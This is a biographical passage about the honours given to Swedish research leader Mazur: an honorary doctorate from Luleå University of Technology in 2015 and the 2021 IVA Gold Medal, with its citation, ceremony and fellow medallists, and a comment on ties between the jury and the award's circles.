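Luleå University of Technology, in northern Sweden, made her an honorary doctor of philosophy in 2015. The university's *Our honorary doctors* gives her job, "Head of Research", but no individual reason for the award. According to the same source, the university usually gives the degree to people who chose a path outside academia but have contributed to research, and it wants to connect them with the research community. Mazur was a slightly unusual choice because she already had a doctorate and the title of docent.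 But she had left academia 20 years earlier, and the university had honoured another head of industrial research, Alan Begg, in 2014.

The IVA Gold Medal of 2021 is the most substantial of these awards, and the only one whose stated reasons cover her whole career. IVA has awarded the medal since 1921 for contributions to technology, business and society. The jury cited her "outstanding contributions as a leader" of research and innovation, both in companies and at universities, and her commitment to collaboration in areas important to society's development. The point about collaboration fits her work at WASP, which she chaired at the time.

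She received the medal on 29 October 2021, at the academy's annual meeting, with the King and Queen present. The other medallists that year were Sverker Sörlin, Lars Börjesson and Mikael Dolsten. IVA also invited her to give the main talk at a public webinar in December.

She already belonged to the academy that awarded the medal, and Marcus Wallenberg was its chair at the end of that year. In a country the size of Sweden, the people who lead industrial research, fund it and give prizes for it often know each other, so the overlap is no evidence that he influenced the jury. But it does make the medal better evidence of her standing among close colleagues than of how outsiders judged her work.
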